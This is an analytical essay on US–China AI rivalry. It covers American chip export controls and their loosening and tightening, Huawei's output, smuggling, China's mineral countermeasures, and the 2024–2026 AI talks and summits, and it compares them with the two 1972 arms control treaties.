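Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to AI chips as part of their rivalry, and since 2024 the two governments have held talks about AI. Together, the controls and talks form a rough experiment. If rivalry drives AI, the controls should have changed what China builds, and loosening them should have undone some of the change. If AI drives the rivalry, agreement about AI should have eased other disputes. Tariffs, elections and the AI boom also affected the results, so the record can more easily weaken an explanation than prove one.

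### What Washington restricted

The October 2022 rules required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines that make advanced chips, and officials would normally refuse one. The rules also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that fell just below the limits. After Washington restricted those in October 2023, Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s by the time the Trump administration halted sales in April 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The administration reversed the decision three months later.

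The next loosening came in December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a much better chip, the H200, with the US government taking a 25 percent cut. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best (Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026)). A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Sellers had to certify that American customers had enough chips, and an outside tester in the United States had to check the product before export (Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026)).

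Very few H200s reached China. American regulators wanted Chinese buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware mainly for their operations abroad (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). On 16 November the department tightened the controls again by restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips they rent in data centres abroad.

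| Date | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Widens the chip controls | Bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs; halts H20 sales | Requires licences to export seven rare earths |
| July 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | Discourages companies from buying H20s |
| September–October 2025 | Extends trade restrictions to firms that blacklisted companies own | Widens its rare earth controls |
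| November 2025 | Begins a trade truce | Suspends many of its mineral controls for a year |
| January 2026 | Agrees to consider H200 sales | Tells some companies to buy H200s only in special cases |
| November 2026 | Restricts rented chips abroad | Threatens countermeasures, but keeps the mineral ban suspended |

### Did the controls slow China?

The gap in computing power is the best evidence that they did. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that American AI companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Leading Chinese developers have repeatedly complained that a shortage of computing power makes it hard to compete.

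Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their combined computing power will be less than 4 percent of that of Nvidia's. Huawei's will match about 880,000 H100s, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and Nvidia's will match 23 million.

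The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. South Korean and American companies make nearly all of it, and the US government has banned its sale to China. About a third of the chips Huawei is making in 2026 use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei had to use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, was more optimistic about Chinese factories, but its forecast covered processors, which are of little use without memory.

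These figures don't show how much difference the controls made. Nvidia had about 90 percent of China's AI chip market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so Huawei was already far behind. American companies were also outspending Chinese ones five to one in 2022, when the controls were less than three months old. The gap has doubled since then, partly because American companies began spending far more on AI. Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them.

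Smugglers have also evaded the controls. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought China the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The plausible range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

China trails the United States by less in AI models than in chips. Goujon and colleagues found that the gap in models had narrowed while the gap in data centres had widened. They attribute the narrowing to better algorithms, ways around the controls, and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Critics of the controls can argue that chips matter less than Washington thought, while defenders can answer that Chinese developers kept up partly by using American chips and copying American models.

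The November 2026 rule may help settle this. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggling (Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*). If Washington enforces the rule and Chinese models fall further behind, access to foreign chips was probably keeping them close. If they keep pace, the controls may never have reduced the quality of Chinese models much.

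### Did the controls make China more self-reliant?

Critics say the controls have "already largely backfired" (quoted in Tom's Hardware) because they gave Chinese companies a reason to replace American suppliers. Huawei's output has grown faster than many people expected. The Council on Foreign Relations article *China's AI Chip Deficit* defended the controls by arguing that even 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, would provide only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei did make about 800,000. The article underestimated how likely that number was, but it was right that Huawei would remain far behind.

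The memory maker YMTC is a clearer example of self-reliance. After Washington blacklisted it in 2022, YMTC turned to Chinese suppliers of chipmaking machines, which reportedly now provide more than half its equipment. By early 2026 it had 13 percent of the world market for NAND, the chips that store data in phones and computers. YMTC's case is better evidence than a general rise in Chinese output because the company changed suppliers after a specific restriction. But making NAND depends less on the advanced machines that China can't buy or build, so YMTC's success may be hard to repeat with AI chips.

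Chinese makers of chipmaking machines have also gained on their foreign rivals. Goujon and colleagues report that sales by the five largest grew at 36 percent a year from mid-2024, while the five leading foreign companies' sales in China fell by 3 percent a year. Foreign companies still had about three quarters of the market. Their sales had risen sharply in 2023 and early 2024, probably in part because Chinese factories were stocking up before the rules tightened, so some of the later fall may have been a return to normal.

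The controls mostly target advanced chips, so older types offer a useful comparison. China's share of world production of older chips rose from about 17 percent in 2015 to 32 percent in 2023, or about 2 percentage points a year, and then to 40 percent in 2025, or about 4 points a year. China was therefore becoming more self-reliant before the controls, and in products that they largely don't restrict. The faster growth since 2023 may mean that the controls strengthened this effort, but companies plan factories years ahead, and China's carmakers and other manufacturers were also buying more chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says only that the controls "correlate" with faster Chinese chip production. The AI boom would probably have increased that production anyway.

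After the United States loosened its controls, Chinese officials told some companies that they would approve purchases of H200s only in special circumstances, such as university research. The loosening was the closest thing to a test of how China would act without the controls. If Beijing had wanted its own chips only because it couldn't buy American ones, Chinese companies should have bought large numbers of H200s in 2026. Beijing evidently wants a domestic chip industry even when better foreign chips are for sale.

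This does not show that Beijing would have wanted one as much if the controls had never existed. Washington allowed sales of the H20, stopped them and allowed them again within about two years. A buyer with that experience has good reason to expect another cut-off, so lifting a restriction doesn't restore the earlier trust. The H200 offer also came with conditions that made the chip less attractive.

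The two sides' claims can both be true. The controls have probably left China with less computing power this decade than it would have had without them, and have probably made it more determined to do without American suppliers next decade. The size of either effect is unknown.

### China's countermeasures

China responded to the chip controls by restricting exports of minerals, many of which have nothing to do with AI. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, which is used in satellites and military equipment as well as chips. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes China's December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States as retaliation for the Biden administration's wider chip controls. So a dispute about AI spread to other goods, as the feedback view predicts.

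The next round began with Trump's tariffs, which had little to do with AI. China followed them in April 2025 with controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The controls helped persuade Washington to back down in the trade war. When the two presidents agreed to a truce that autumn, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals.

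China gave up much less. It suspended some restrictions but continued to require export licences, and it still bans sales to the American military, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund explains in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In September 2026 Washington was still trying to restore rare earth shipments to levels it considered appropriate.

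The rule on rented chips was then another test of how China responds. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the presidents' understandings and threatened countermeasures. But eight days after the rule appeared, the ministry extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January 2027. It could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told Bloomberg that China was "having some patience" but might still act.

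An American restriction therefore does not automatically lead to a Chinese one. Xi had reasons to want calm, including a Communist Party congress in 2027 and another meeting with Trump in December. Each country's ability to hurt the other may also have encouraged restraint, since Washington could enforce the new rule strictly and Beijing could cut off minerals that American factories need.

### What the two governments agreed about AI

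American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima, and the White House wrote that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

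The agreement did not ease the dispute over chips. At the same meeting, Xi criticised the export controls, saying "'Small yard, high fences' is not what a major country should pursue" (KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024)). Within weeks, Biden widened the controls and China banned the mineral sales.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) said the two countries should build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that came from Xi. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) notes that the two governments' accounts differed on commercial details, geopolitics and rare earths.

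When Xi visited Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments published almost identical sentences about AI, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints together. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, planned another exchange in November and agreed to establish a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still called it AI.

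The incident channel needs much more work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. A likely example is an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in the other country.

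Trump did not treat the talks as a step towards restraint. He told reporters in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and didn't want to share its lead, which he estimated at a year or more (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

The November meeting in Shenzhen produced larger claims but less in writing. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump also spoke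 of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

| Meeting | In writing | Only in speech |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both governments: humans should control nuclear use | Xi's criticism of chip controls |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A relationship of "strategic stability" | |
| Washington, September 2026 | Both governments: an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Trump's refusal to slow down or share the American lead |
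| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Chinese account: AI should always remain under human control | Bessent's report on military decisions; Trump's "joint guardrails" |

Trump and Xi's promise to keep humans in charge of military AI is unwritten, so the two governments can later disagree about what it meant. Bessent referred to "any military decisions" and also to "major military actions", and the second phrase would leave out many uses of AI. Neither government has said how it would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

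None of the written commitments limits how powerful an AI system either country may build, so the talks can't show whether restraining AI would ease the rivalry. The AI dialogue began almost a year after the trade truce of late 2025, which suggests that better relations helped make the talks possible. Danger from AI may also have helped. Goujon and colleagues argue that recent models' hacking abilities frightened both governments and pushed them towards common rules, but also increased American demands for tighter controls on China.

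### Two treaties from 1972

Washington and Moscow signed two arms control treaties within weeks of each other in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which lasted thirty years, limited each country's defences against nuclear missiles to two sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons outright, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it almost from the start.

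The same two governments signed both treaties at the same stage of their rivalry, so hostility alone cannot explain the difference. One explanation is that the superpowers could see each other's missile defences. These needed huge radars that took years to build, and the missile-defence treaty protected the satellites that watched for them. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow denied the breach for years, admitted it in 1989 and then took the radar down. The biological treaty had no inspections, and weapons laboratories were much harder to recognise than radars.

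The two treaties also gave the sides different reasons to comply. If either side had built large missile defences, the other could have added missiles to overwhelm them, so both had reason to avoid an expensive contest that neither expected to win. Secret cheating on the biological weapons treaty provoked no such response, and the United States had already given up such weapons.

The missile treaty survived the most hostile years of the late Cold War and Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The United States withdrew in 2002, when its relations with Moscow were fairly good, because it wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea. This fits poorly with Gray's view that arms control works only between states that don't need it. But the treaty did not end the rivalry, and both countries kept adding warheads.

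Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement is more like the biological weapons treaty, because a satellite can't show whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation, and a government might gain a military advantage by breaking its promise. Limits on large data centres would be closer to the missile treaty, because satellites can find the buildings, though they can't show what the chips inside are doing.

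### What the record says about causes

In 2026, AI improved very quickly and became much better at hacking, yet Trump and Xi met three times and preserved their truce. If AI were the main driver of the rivalry, relations should have worsened. This counts against the idea that each advance in AI makes the two countries more hostile. It is weaker evidence against the idea that AI keeps relations from improving further, since chips remained one of the main disputes and Trump gave the American lead as a reason not to cooperate more.

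The controls support the view that rivalry influences AI, though not always by speeding it up. Hostility led Washington to deny China chips, and Goujon and colleagues think this encouraged Chinese developers to focus on cheap models that companies can run themselves and on putting AI to practical use. Rivalry has probably changed the kind of AI China builds more than it has increased the amount.

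Companies clearly influenced the controls, but chipmakers mostly wanted more trade with China. Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. A week after the November rule, Trump helped Jensen Huang, a leading opponent of strict controls, return as head of Nvidia. Lobbying may explain some reversals in American policy, but not why Washington treated China as a threat in the first place.

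The strongest evidence for the feedback view comes from late 2024, when wider chip controls led to the mineral ban. November 2026 offers less support because Beijing held back, though that may only be a delay. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the suspension of the mineral ban expires on 27 January. If Beijing lets the ban return and cites the rule on rented chips, a dispute over AI will again have spread to the rest of the relationship.
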